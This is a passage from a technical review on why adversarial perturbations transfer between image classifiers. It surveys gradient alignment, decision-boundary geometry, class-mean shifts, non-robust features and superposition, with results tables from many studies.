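This conclusion depends on the large budget. With a budget of 2, the same sum would put the undefended target within reach on an average image, but not the defended one. Some images may also need much more than the average, since an average total of 2.27 guarantees only that at least 55% of images need less than 5. The true share was probably higher.

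Paiton and colleagues later measured decision boundaries on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training did move them further from the pictures. In control experiments, they also found similar curvature across architectures, random seeds and levels of test accuracy. But boundaries with the same distance and curvature can still lie in different directions from a picture, and Paiton and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between models.

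### Large networks with nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine between the two networks' gradients at each photograph. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. This seems to contradict the idea that models share adversarial directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by arguing that perturbations align with weights that different models have in common.

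Yet large enough perturbations did transfer. The table shows how often the networks still gave the correct label. For the attacks, it excludes the source network.

| Perturbation | Root-mean-square size (0–255 scale) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small, from an optimisation attack | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Large, from an optimisation attack | 22.5–23.8 | 5–39% |
| One step along the source's gradient | 23.5–23.7 | 7–25% |
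| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |

A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it is about eight times the typical size for unrelated directions in a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Suppose, as an invented example, that the target model has a flat boundary 0.3 away along its own gradient. A perturbation whose direction has a cosine of 0.02 with that gradient reaches the boundary at a length of $0.3/0.02 = 15$, which is within the range of the large perturbations. A random direction typically needs a length of about 115. So a slight alignment can be enough when the target's boundary is very close.

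Liu and colleagues mapped the decision boundaries of five networks around a photograph of an anemone fish. They plotted the label each network gave as they changed the image along two axes, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. The regions where the networks gave the correct label had very similar outlines.

Two models can have nearly perpendicular gradients and still have matching boundaries on a map, because the map shows only two dimensions. Let $u$, $p$ and $q$ be the changes to a picture along three perpendicular directions. Suppose model A makes an error when $u + 7p$ exceeds 1, and model B when $u + 7q$ exceeds 1. Their gradients, (1, 7, 0) and (1, 0, 7), have a cosine of $1/50 = 0.02$. But on any map that leaves $p$ and $q$ at zero, both models have the same boundary, at $u = 1$. Following A's gradient fools A after a distance of 0.14 and B only after 7.1,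 while moving along $u$ fools both after a distance of 1.

This example doesn't fully explain the fish map, because one of the map's axes was VGG-16's own gradient. If the boundaries were flat, VGG-16's would be much closer to the picture than the others along that axis. Instead, the map, which covers only one photograph, showed a small hole of wrong labels inside VGG-16's correct region, while the region's outer boundary was close to those of the other networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that holes like this explain why small perturbations fool the source but rarely transfer. On this reading, the gradient at the picture mostly reflects nearby details peculiar to one network, while the networks share the larger outline. Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this, since averaging the source's gradient over noisy copies of the picture brought it closer to the target's.

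### Leaving one region or entering another

An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the correctly labelled region, and the edge of that region was in much the same place across the networks. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of one chosen label, and the layout of regions further from the photograph differed between networks, even among the three ResNets. When two networks both mislabelled an image made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. That is far above chance, since there are 999 possible wrong labels, but too low for targeted attacks to transfer reliably.

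Liu and colleagues found that targeted images made with the optimisation attack always produced the chosen label on the source network, but did so at most 4% of the time on other networks. Single-step targeted attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, even on the source. The map suggests why, since no network assigned more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels anywhere on it. A single-step attack moves along one line, which crosses even fewer regions and usually misses the one with the chosen label.

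Computing the image on four networks at once raised targeted success on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. These perturbations were larger, about 30, but images made on single networks reached only 5% at that size. On a map drawn for one of these attacks, the regions with the chosen label lined up well for the four source networks, and the fifth network had a much smaller region in about the same place. An attacker who uses several sources is thus more likely to find a place where the target's region overlaps the sources' regions. Recent single-source attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues achieved much higher targeted success, so the disagreement between networks makes targeted transfer harder but does not prevent it.

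### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage a transferred perturbation does. They treat the target's loss as linear near the picture. If $\hat g$ is the source's gradient and $g$ the target's, a step of L2 length ε along $\hat g$ raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

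where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would follow $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\|g\|$. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is therefore the share of the direct attack's gain that survives the transfer. It predicts which of several sources will do the most damage to a given target.

The size of the target's gradient matters as much as the alignment. For a target with a gradient of length 10 and an alignment of 0.1, the loss rises by 1 per unit of perturbation. It rises by only 0.5 for a better-aligned target with a gradient of length 1 and an alignment of 0.5.

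The formula leaves out how irregular the source model's loss is. Demontis and colleagues measure this by training the source repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of data and recording how much its loss at a given point varies. If the peaks in the loss move each time, a perturbation that reaches a peak on the source is unlikely to reach the same peak on the target.

The experiments tested these ideas on two binary classification tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting malware in the DREBIN dataset. They used several kinds of classifier, each in a simple, strongly regularised version and a more complex one. For the digit task, the source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 examples.

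Alignment predicted transfer well. The better aligned two models were, the closer a transferred attack's error rate came to a direct attack's, and the more similar the two perturbations were. Within each kind of classifier, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Attacks made on the simpler versions also transferred better on average, even when those versions were trained on only a fifth of the data, because their loss varied less between training samples. However, images made on simple models needed larger perturbations to cross the boundary.

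Gradient size is useful only for comparing models of the same kind. The complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients in the digit test but was not the easiest model to fool. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient, yet transferred attacks fooled them easily on digits. One tree tested whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the tree's output. An attacker also can't compute the alignment without the target's gradient, so in practice alignment is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack.

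### Why transfer can work better in one direction

Wu and colleagues objected that similarity between models cannot fully explain transfer. In their tests, iterative attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but those built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9%. (Their text gives the second figure as 19.1%, but their table lists that as the single-step result.) Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

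The formula of Demontis and colleagues allows attacks to transfer better in one direction than the other, because it contains the target's full gradient but only the direction of the source's. The earlier example can be extended with a model C that ignores $p$ and $q$ and makes an error when $u$ exceeds 1. The cosine between the gradients of A and C is 0.14 whichever model is the source. A step of length 2 along C's gradient raises $u$ to 2 and fools both models. A step of the same length along A's gradient raises $u$ by only 0.28, so it does not fool C. Model C is the better source and the harder target, as the simple classifiers were in the experiments.

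The measured boundary gaps are also asymmetric. The gap along a fixed line is the same whichever model comes first, but the adversarial direction depends on the source model, so swapping the two models can change the gap. For example, the gaps are large when the support vector machine is the source. The objection therefore applies to the general claim that similar boundaries cause transfer, but not to distances measured along the line an attack takes.

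For DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, the difference seems to come mainly from the source model rather than the target. In the results of Wu and colleagues, the two were about equally easy to fool with iterative attacks from two ResNets, which succeeded on an average of 49.8% of images against VGG-13 and 48.1% against DenseNet-121. In the other direction, attacks from VGG-13 fooled the same ResNets on only 18.8% of images, while attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled them on 57.3%. This comparison would be misleading if ResNets resemble DenseNets more than they resemble VGG networks, which is likely because ResNets and DenseNets both have connections that skip layers.

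Local roughness in the source model's loss explains only a little of the difference in success rates between the two directions. In a second experiment with more steps, the rates were 62.2% and 24.1% with plain gradients, and 82.2% and 49.2% with gradients averaged over noisy copies. Averaging reduced the difference only from 38 percentage points to 33.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other between networks of the same family. On MNIST, single-step adversarial images made on a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with eight on 49.4% of pictures, but images made on the eight-layer network fooled the two-layer one on only 29.2%. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern among 20 convolutional networks. AlexNet, one of the simplest, was the best source for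 eight of 14 attacks. RegNet_X_32GF, a large network, was the worst source for eight and the easiest target for all 14. VGG-11 was an exception, since it is fairly small but was the worst source for two of the targeted attacks.

These success rates may include errors that the attacks did not cause. Ten of the 14 attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time after transfer, while direct attacks averaged 87%, even though attacks should normally work best on the model they were made for.

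Two recent studies disagree about whether adversarial images transfer better when they are made on robust models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation budget of 16, and found that images made on adversarially trained models lowered other models' accuracy more than images made on ordinary ones. This agrees with the idea that robust training removes much of the model-specific part of the gradient. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and chose one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Robustness did not reliably predict how well images made on the chosen models transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack.

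Both results can be right, because one compares robust models with ordinary ones and the other compares robust models with each other. The second result is also only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with about ten models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Similar representations are not similar boundaries

Klause and Bunzel tried to predict transfer from how similar two networks are internally. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how the two networks' internal values group the same inputs. The score did not correlate consistently with transfer across the networks for any attack. The scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make a real relationship hard to detect. A decision tree predicted success rates accurately for some attacks, but those rates varied so little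 that guessing the average would have worked nearly as well.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a reason why internal similarity could be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one network computes internal values $\phi(x)$ and then the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network can use the values $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give every picture the same score. Their boundaries are therefore identical and every perturbation transfers perfectly, although their internal values may look quite different. Centred kernel alignment ignores a rotation of those values but not an uneven stretching, so it can give such a pair a similarity below 1.

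By contrast, a perturbation $\delta$ added directly to the internal values changes the first network's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the change in the second score is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. When $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, that change is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ as large as the change in the first score.

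Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Targeted perturbations of the pictures worked nearly as well on the other networks as on the one they were made for. Perturbations of a network's internal values worked on that network but mostly failed on the others, with some transfer at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. The networks had therefore learned to respond similarly to changes in the picture, although they arranged their internal values differently.

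## Do transferable directions come from the data?

The networks that Gupta and colleagues compared had the same architecture and training set, so either could explain why attacks transferred between the networks. Perturbations also transfer between different architectures, so the data are the more likely source of the shared directions. Several theories of how data could produce these directions differ on which perturbations should transfer.

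### The difference between two averages

The simplest shared direction needs no model at all. Average all the 3s in MNIST and all the 7s, then shift each 3 a little in the direction that leads from the average 3 to the average 7, and each 7 the opposite way. If $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two average pictures, a shift of L2 length ε is

$$r = -\,\varepsilon\, y\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad \delta = \tfrac12(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}).$$

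Every accurate linear classifier is vulnerable to this shift. Let its score be $w \cdot x + b$, positive for one class and negative for the other. If it gets every picture right, the first class has a positive average score and the second a negative one. The gap between those averages is $2\,w\cdot\delta$, so $w\cdot\delta$ must be positive, and the shift pushes every score towards the wrong sign. If the classes are equally common, scores have an average size of $w\cdot\delta$, and each unit of shift changes them by $w\cdot\delta/\|\delta\|$. The average length needed to reach the boundary is therefore

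$$\frac{w\cdot\delta}{w\cdot\delta/\|\delta\|} = \|\delta\|,$$

which is half the distance between the two average pictures, whatever the weights are.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* extends this to classifiers with the score $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi$ turns a picture into a list of internal features. In a neural network, $\phi$ is everything before the last layer. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages of those features, and $\Delta$ the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. The pixel shift changes the features by

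$$\phi(x+r)-\phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp},$$

where $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is a sideways vector of the same length as $\delta_\phi$. The theorem states that the shift fools the classifier on at least some pictures if $\Delta$ is much larger than the error rate and

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

The shift must still point mainly towards the other class after passing through $\phi$, and it must be long enough to make up for any sideways movement. The paper prints $1-\Delta$ instead of the $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$ in the formula above, which is a mistake because a unit vector with cosine $\Delta$ to one direction can have a component as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$ at right angles to it. The mistake doesn't affect linear classifiers, because their features are the pixels and nothing moves sideways.

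Tramèr and colleagues tested the shift on 3s and 7s from MNIST with ε = 4. Some altered digits show a faint trace of the other digit but remain easy to read.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, shifted | Cosine Δ | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
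| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

A shift computed without any model reduced the accuracy of three of the four classifiers to about 50%, the score expected from guessing, or lower. The condition fails for the convolutional network because its layers do not preserve the direction well enough. The network still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The "yes" for the quadratic model is less certain than it appears, because correcting the slip raises the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ from 0.96 to 1.69.

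A version of the attack for all ten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network, with the other models in between. On the Android programs in DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

The argument that transferable directions come from the data is strongest where a linear classifier already does well. Linear classifiers on raw pixels do badly on photographs of varied objects, and there the difference between the average images of two classes is a much less plausible explanation for the attack directions that large networks share.

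### Two pixels that stop the transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether transfer is inevitable. They tested the hypothesis that if two models are accurate and both are vulnerable to adversarial images, then images made on one will fool the other. The hypothesis held on ordinary images of 3s and 7s, where gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time.

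They then altered two pixels at the centre of every picture so that the two had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The sign of their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model can't use the pattern, because neither pixel alone helps to tell a 3 from a 7.

Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and reversing the two-pixel pattern fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

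This example refutes the hypothesis as a general rule, but the dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. The example also shows why the class-mean argument can fail. The two pixels have the same averages in both classes, so the shift between the average pictures leaves them unchanged and misses the feature the quadratic model uses.

### One direction for a whole family of classifiers

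Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, looked for a single direction that works on every classifier of a given type that labels a training set correctly. A direction works if moving along it eventually changes the label, no matter how far that takes. Half of all directions meet this requirement for any one linear classifier, but it is harder to find one that meets it for all the classifiers at once.

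The analysis of linear classifiers uses the weights $w^*$ of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training pictures. These weights are proportional to the difference between weighted averages of the two classes, so the argument about class means applies again. Even the difference between one picture from each class would be enough.

The maximum-margin direction $w^*$ usefully comes with a step length. Let $\gamma^*$ be the distance from the maximum-margin classifier's boundary to the nearest picture. If every picture moves along $w^*$ towards the other class by slightly more than $\gamma^*$, the nearest edges of the two classes pass each other, and every linear classifier that was right on all the original pictures now gets at least one wrong. The paper also claims that some fixed length fools every such classifier on every picture, but this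 doesn't follow, because a boundary can run almost parallel to $w^*$, and a picture far from that boundary may need an arbitrarily long step to cross it.

A second theorem covers two linear classifiers trained independently on separate samples of $n$ pictures. It assumes that no picture is longer than $R$, that no weight vector is longer than $B$, and that each classifier gives the correct label with a score of at least 1 on all but a share $\rho$ of its own training pictures. Then, with probability at least $1-4/n^2$, one direction works on both classifiers for at least

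$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

pictures from each sample. With 10,000 pictures and ρ = 5%, that is $7{,}786 - 200BR$. The product $BR$ is the highest score any picture could receive, so the guarantee disappears if that score can exceed about 39.

Among neural networks, the theorems cover only a narrow type, with one hidden layer, output weights that are all zero or positive, and the answer "+" when the output exceeds a positive threshold. This makes the region labelled "−" convex. Let $v$ be the step from any "−" picture in the training set to any "+" picture in it. If one could move along $v$ forever from some point in the "−" region without leaving it, convexity means the same would be true from every other point in the region, including the "−" training picture. But moving along $v$ from that picture reaches the "+" picture, which lies outside the region. So moving far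 enough along $v$ leads out of the "−" region from every point in it, for every network of this type that labels the two pictures correctly. The theorem provides no direction for leaving the "+" region, and real networks have output weights of both signs.

A linear classifier has convex regions on both sides of its boundary, so $v$ works on linear classifiers too. The reverse can fail. Put "+" pictures at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a "−" picture at (0, −1). The maximum-margin direction for leaving the "−" side is straight up. Now let a network answer "+" whenever the first coordinate is more than ½ from zero. It labels all three pictures correctly, but going straight up from (0, −1) never changes the first coordinate, so the network's answer stays "−". The step from (0, −1) to (1, 1) changes both answers halfway along. (The network printed in the paper gives all three pictures the same label,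 so this is a simpler substitute.)

In tests on MNIST with 50 networks and 50 support vector machines, images made on the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did. Images made on the support vector machines were only slightly better than noise at fooling the networks. This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, who found that images made on simpler models transferred better. The theorem does not resolve the conflict, because an attack on one complex network would not produce $v$. An attacker who follows that network's gradient may find a direction that fools no other model.

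### Directions shared across pictures

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many pictures. Charles and colleagues credit Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing in 2017 that such patterns exist for neural networks.

Universal perturbations are unsurprising for a linear classifier, since a pattern that lowers the score of one cat picture lowers the score of every cat picture by the same amount. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so a universal perturbation means that the boundaries near many different pictures share some structure. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundaries near different CIFAR-10 pictures curve strongly in some of the same directions, which also suggests shared structure.

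An attack direction can be shared across pictures, across models, or both. The shift from the average 3 towards the average 7 is shared across both, since it is the same for every 3 and fooled four kinds of model. But a single network could have a weakness that recurs near all its pictures and that no other network has.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well, even on new pictures, but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the features people notice, such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

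They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A fragile feature (they call it "non-robust") meets the first condition but not the second.

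Suppose, with invented numbers, that two measurements with independent noise distinguish cats from dogs. The visible measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint measurement averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier using only the visible measurement is right 84% of the time, and one using only the faint measurement is right 98% of the time. The best linear classifier weights them 1 to 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker moves the faint measurement by 0.2 towards the other class, this classifier's accuracy falls to 9%. Any other classifier that relies on the faint measurement is vulnerable to the same attack. Moving pictures from one class average towards the other also works here, but a typical picture has to move a distance of about 1 to reach the boundary, because this direction mostly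 changes the visible measurement.

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong. For each training picture, they chose a different label, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored the altered picture under that label. A picture that a person would still easily recognize as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

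| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels fixed by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is more striking because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. If every dog in the training set is given the next label along, a network that learned to recognise dogs would get every dog in the test wrong. In the invented example, a classifier trained on this set gives the visible measurement a weight of −1 and the faint one a weight of 40, and it still labels 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. With random labels, it learns to ignore the visible measurement and labels 98% correctly.

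Part of the result has another explanation. A perturbation towards "cat" may contain faint traces of robust features, and a network could learn from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This objection applies less to the fixed-label version, because the strong visible cues there oppose any faint ones.

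To connect these features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Ordinary ResNet-50 attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures. This trend matches the account's prediction, though it rests on only five architectures.

### Images built not to transfer

If fragile features were the whole story, every adversarial image would transfer to some extent. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that hardly transfer at all. The attack lowers the source network's loss on the chosen label $t$ while also lowering the loss of ten other networks on the true label $y$:

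$$\min_{x'}\; J(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_i(x', y).$$

All eleven networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Nakkiran tested the altered images on a newly trained network that the attack had not used, then repeated the experiment with each label shifted to the next class. The last two columns below show how well a network trained on the altered images classified unaltered ones, scored against the true labels and against the shifted labels.

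| Attack | Chosen label on source | Chosen label on new network | After training: true labels | After training: moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Built not to transfer, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When adversarial images did not transfer, the new network trained on them also learned nothing about the true labels. It learned to recognize what the pictures visibly showed, but with the wrong labels. Some adversarial images therefore exploit accidents of one network's weights instead of patterns in the data.

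In reply, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that they had never claimed all adversarial images come from fragile features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens their account of transfer, because removing transfer also removed the learnable patterns. Both sides can be right, since Ilyas and colleagues make a claim about where transferable images come from and Nakkiran makes one about whether untransferable images exist.

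A second experiment by Nakkiran produced vulnerability without any fragile pattern in the data. The pictures were all black or all white (−1 or +1 at every pixel) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these pictures. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

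### How common are the private ones?

Nakkiran's attack is designed not to transfer, so it can't show how often ordinary attacks find weaknesses peculiar to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from new starting weights and compared the copies' average output on each picture before and after the attack. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. If the result is near 0, the attack found a weakness only in the original network.

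The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
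| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

With tiny budgets, most successful attacks on the ordinary network were specific to that network. At 8/255, a common budget in transfer research, almost none were. The table alone does not establish the reason for this decline. Crawford and colleagues conclude that attacks switch to features of the data once the budget allows, but the same decline would appear if larger perturbations overshot the source's boundary by more than the gap between the models' boundaries.

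Other tests in the paper depend less on how the measure works. Crawford and colleagues repeated both wrong-label experiments. With ordinary attack images, accuracy was 62.0% for random labels, close to the 2019 result, and 33.4% for fixed labels, somewhat lower than in 2019. With images built not to transfer, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

Adversarial images made at 16/255 were also put through random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary attack images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Instability and failure to transfer therefore matched closely, though the attack itself may contribute to this, because keeping similar networks on the correct label probably also leaves the image nearer to that label on the attacked network.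 The attacked network had also trained with the same random changes, and the copies all shared its architecture.

Sharpness-aware training affected the two kinds of weakness differently. It reduced the share of private images at small perturbation budgets, but the smallest perturbation that worked through shared features was 0.013 per pixel value, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that minimum to 0.051.

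One result complicates the idea that fragile features are already in the data before a network learns them. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that the features came from. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255 were private. The new network had evidently built new fragile features from the supposedly robust pictures. On this evidence, the features a network learns depend on how it processes pictures as well as on what the pictures contain.

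### Features that share neurons

The superposition hypothesis offers a mechanism inside the network. It holds that networks represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Raising one feature then slightly raises or lowers others.

Suppose a network has two internal dimensions and represents "cat" by (1, 0), "dog" by (0, 1) and "bird" by (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of bird evidence raises the dog score by 0.8 and the cat score by 0.6, so it increases dog's lead over cat by 0.2, even though bird evidence is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs. An attack that adds 0.1 of each of 50 such features increases the lead by 1. If another network represents "bird" by (0.8, 0.6), each unit of bird evidence reduces dog's lead by 0.2, which works against the attack. In this example, transfer depends on whether the two networks arrange their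 features at similar angles.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input held separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the theory predicted. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

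The researchers then changed how often different kinds of evidence occurred together in the training data. When the evidence was independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When classes occurred in pairs, attacks transferred 33% of the time. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. This is the most direct demonstration that statistics in the data can control transfer, because the researchers changed those statistics and measured how transfer changed in response.

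The evidence from images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues gave vision transformers a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether the angles between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The angles therefore accounted for 79% of the variation (the squared correlation) in the first case and 3% in the second. The network with the two-dimensional layer classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. Angles between classes were similar in networks with different starting weights, as the theory requires, but these experiments measured the structure of attacks, not their transfer.

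Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial images. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they had to measure superposition indirectly, by the error of a second network trained to separate the internal values into features. That error was lower for adversarially trained versions, as expected if they had less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, iterative attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis did not test transfer, and they acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network.

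### Which perturbations should transfer?

| Account | Should transfer | Should not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | Shifts towards another class's average picture, between models whose features preserve that direction | Changes to patterns with the same average in every class, such as the two-pixel product |
| One direction for a family | Long enough steps from a picture of one class towards a picture of another, within the family | Steps that follow one classifier's own shortest route |
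| Fragile features | Changes to predictive patterns that both models have learned | Changes that exploit accidents of one model's weights |
| Superposition | Changes made on a model whose features lie at similar angles | Changes made on a model that arranges the same features differently |

The accounts lead to different predictions about which label a second network will give. If a perturbation works by adding patterns that predict "cat", a second network that has learned those patterns should also label the image "cat". This happened with Nakkiran's ordinary PGD images, to which the new network gave the chosen label 52% to 83% of the time. The large ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested gave the same wrong label less often. Those networks had different architectures, so they may have learned different fragile patterns. Alternatively, some of the perturbations may only have pushed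 images out of the correct region without adding features of any particular class.

If adversarial training removes fragile features, the remaining features should be ones that most models use, and perturbations of them should transfer widely. *Defense That Attacks* reports that the pixels that mattered most to adversarially trained models lay in more meaningful parts of the picture, and that these models were vulnerable to adversarial images made on one another. The paper attributes this to adversarial training making models more alike. If so, a defence that protects each model separately could leave a group of them with the same remaining weaknesses.
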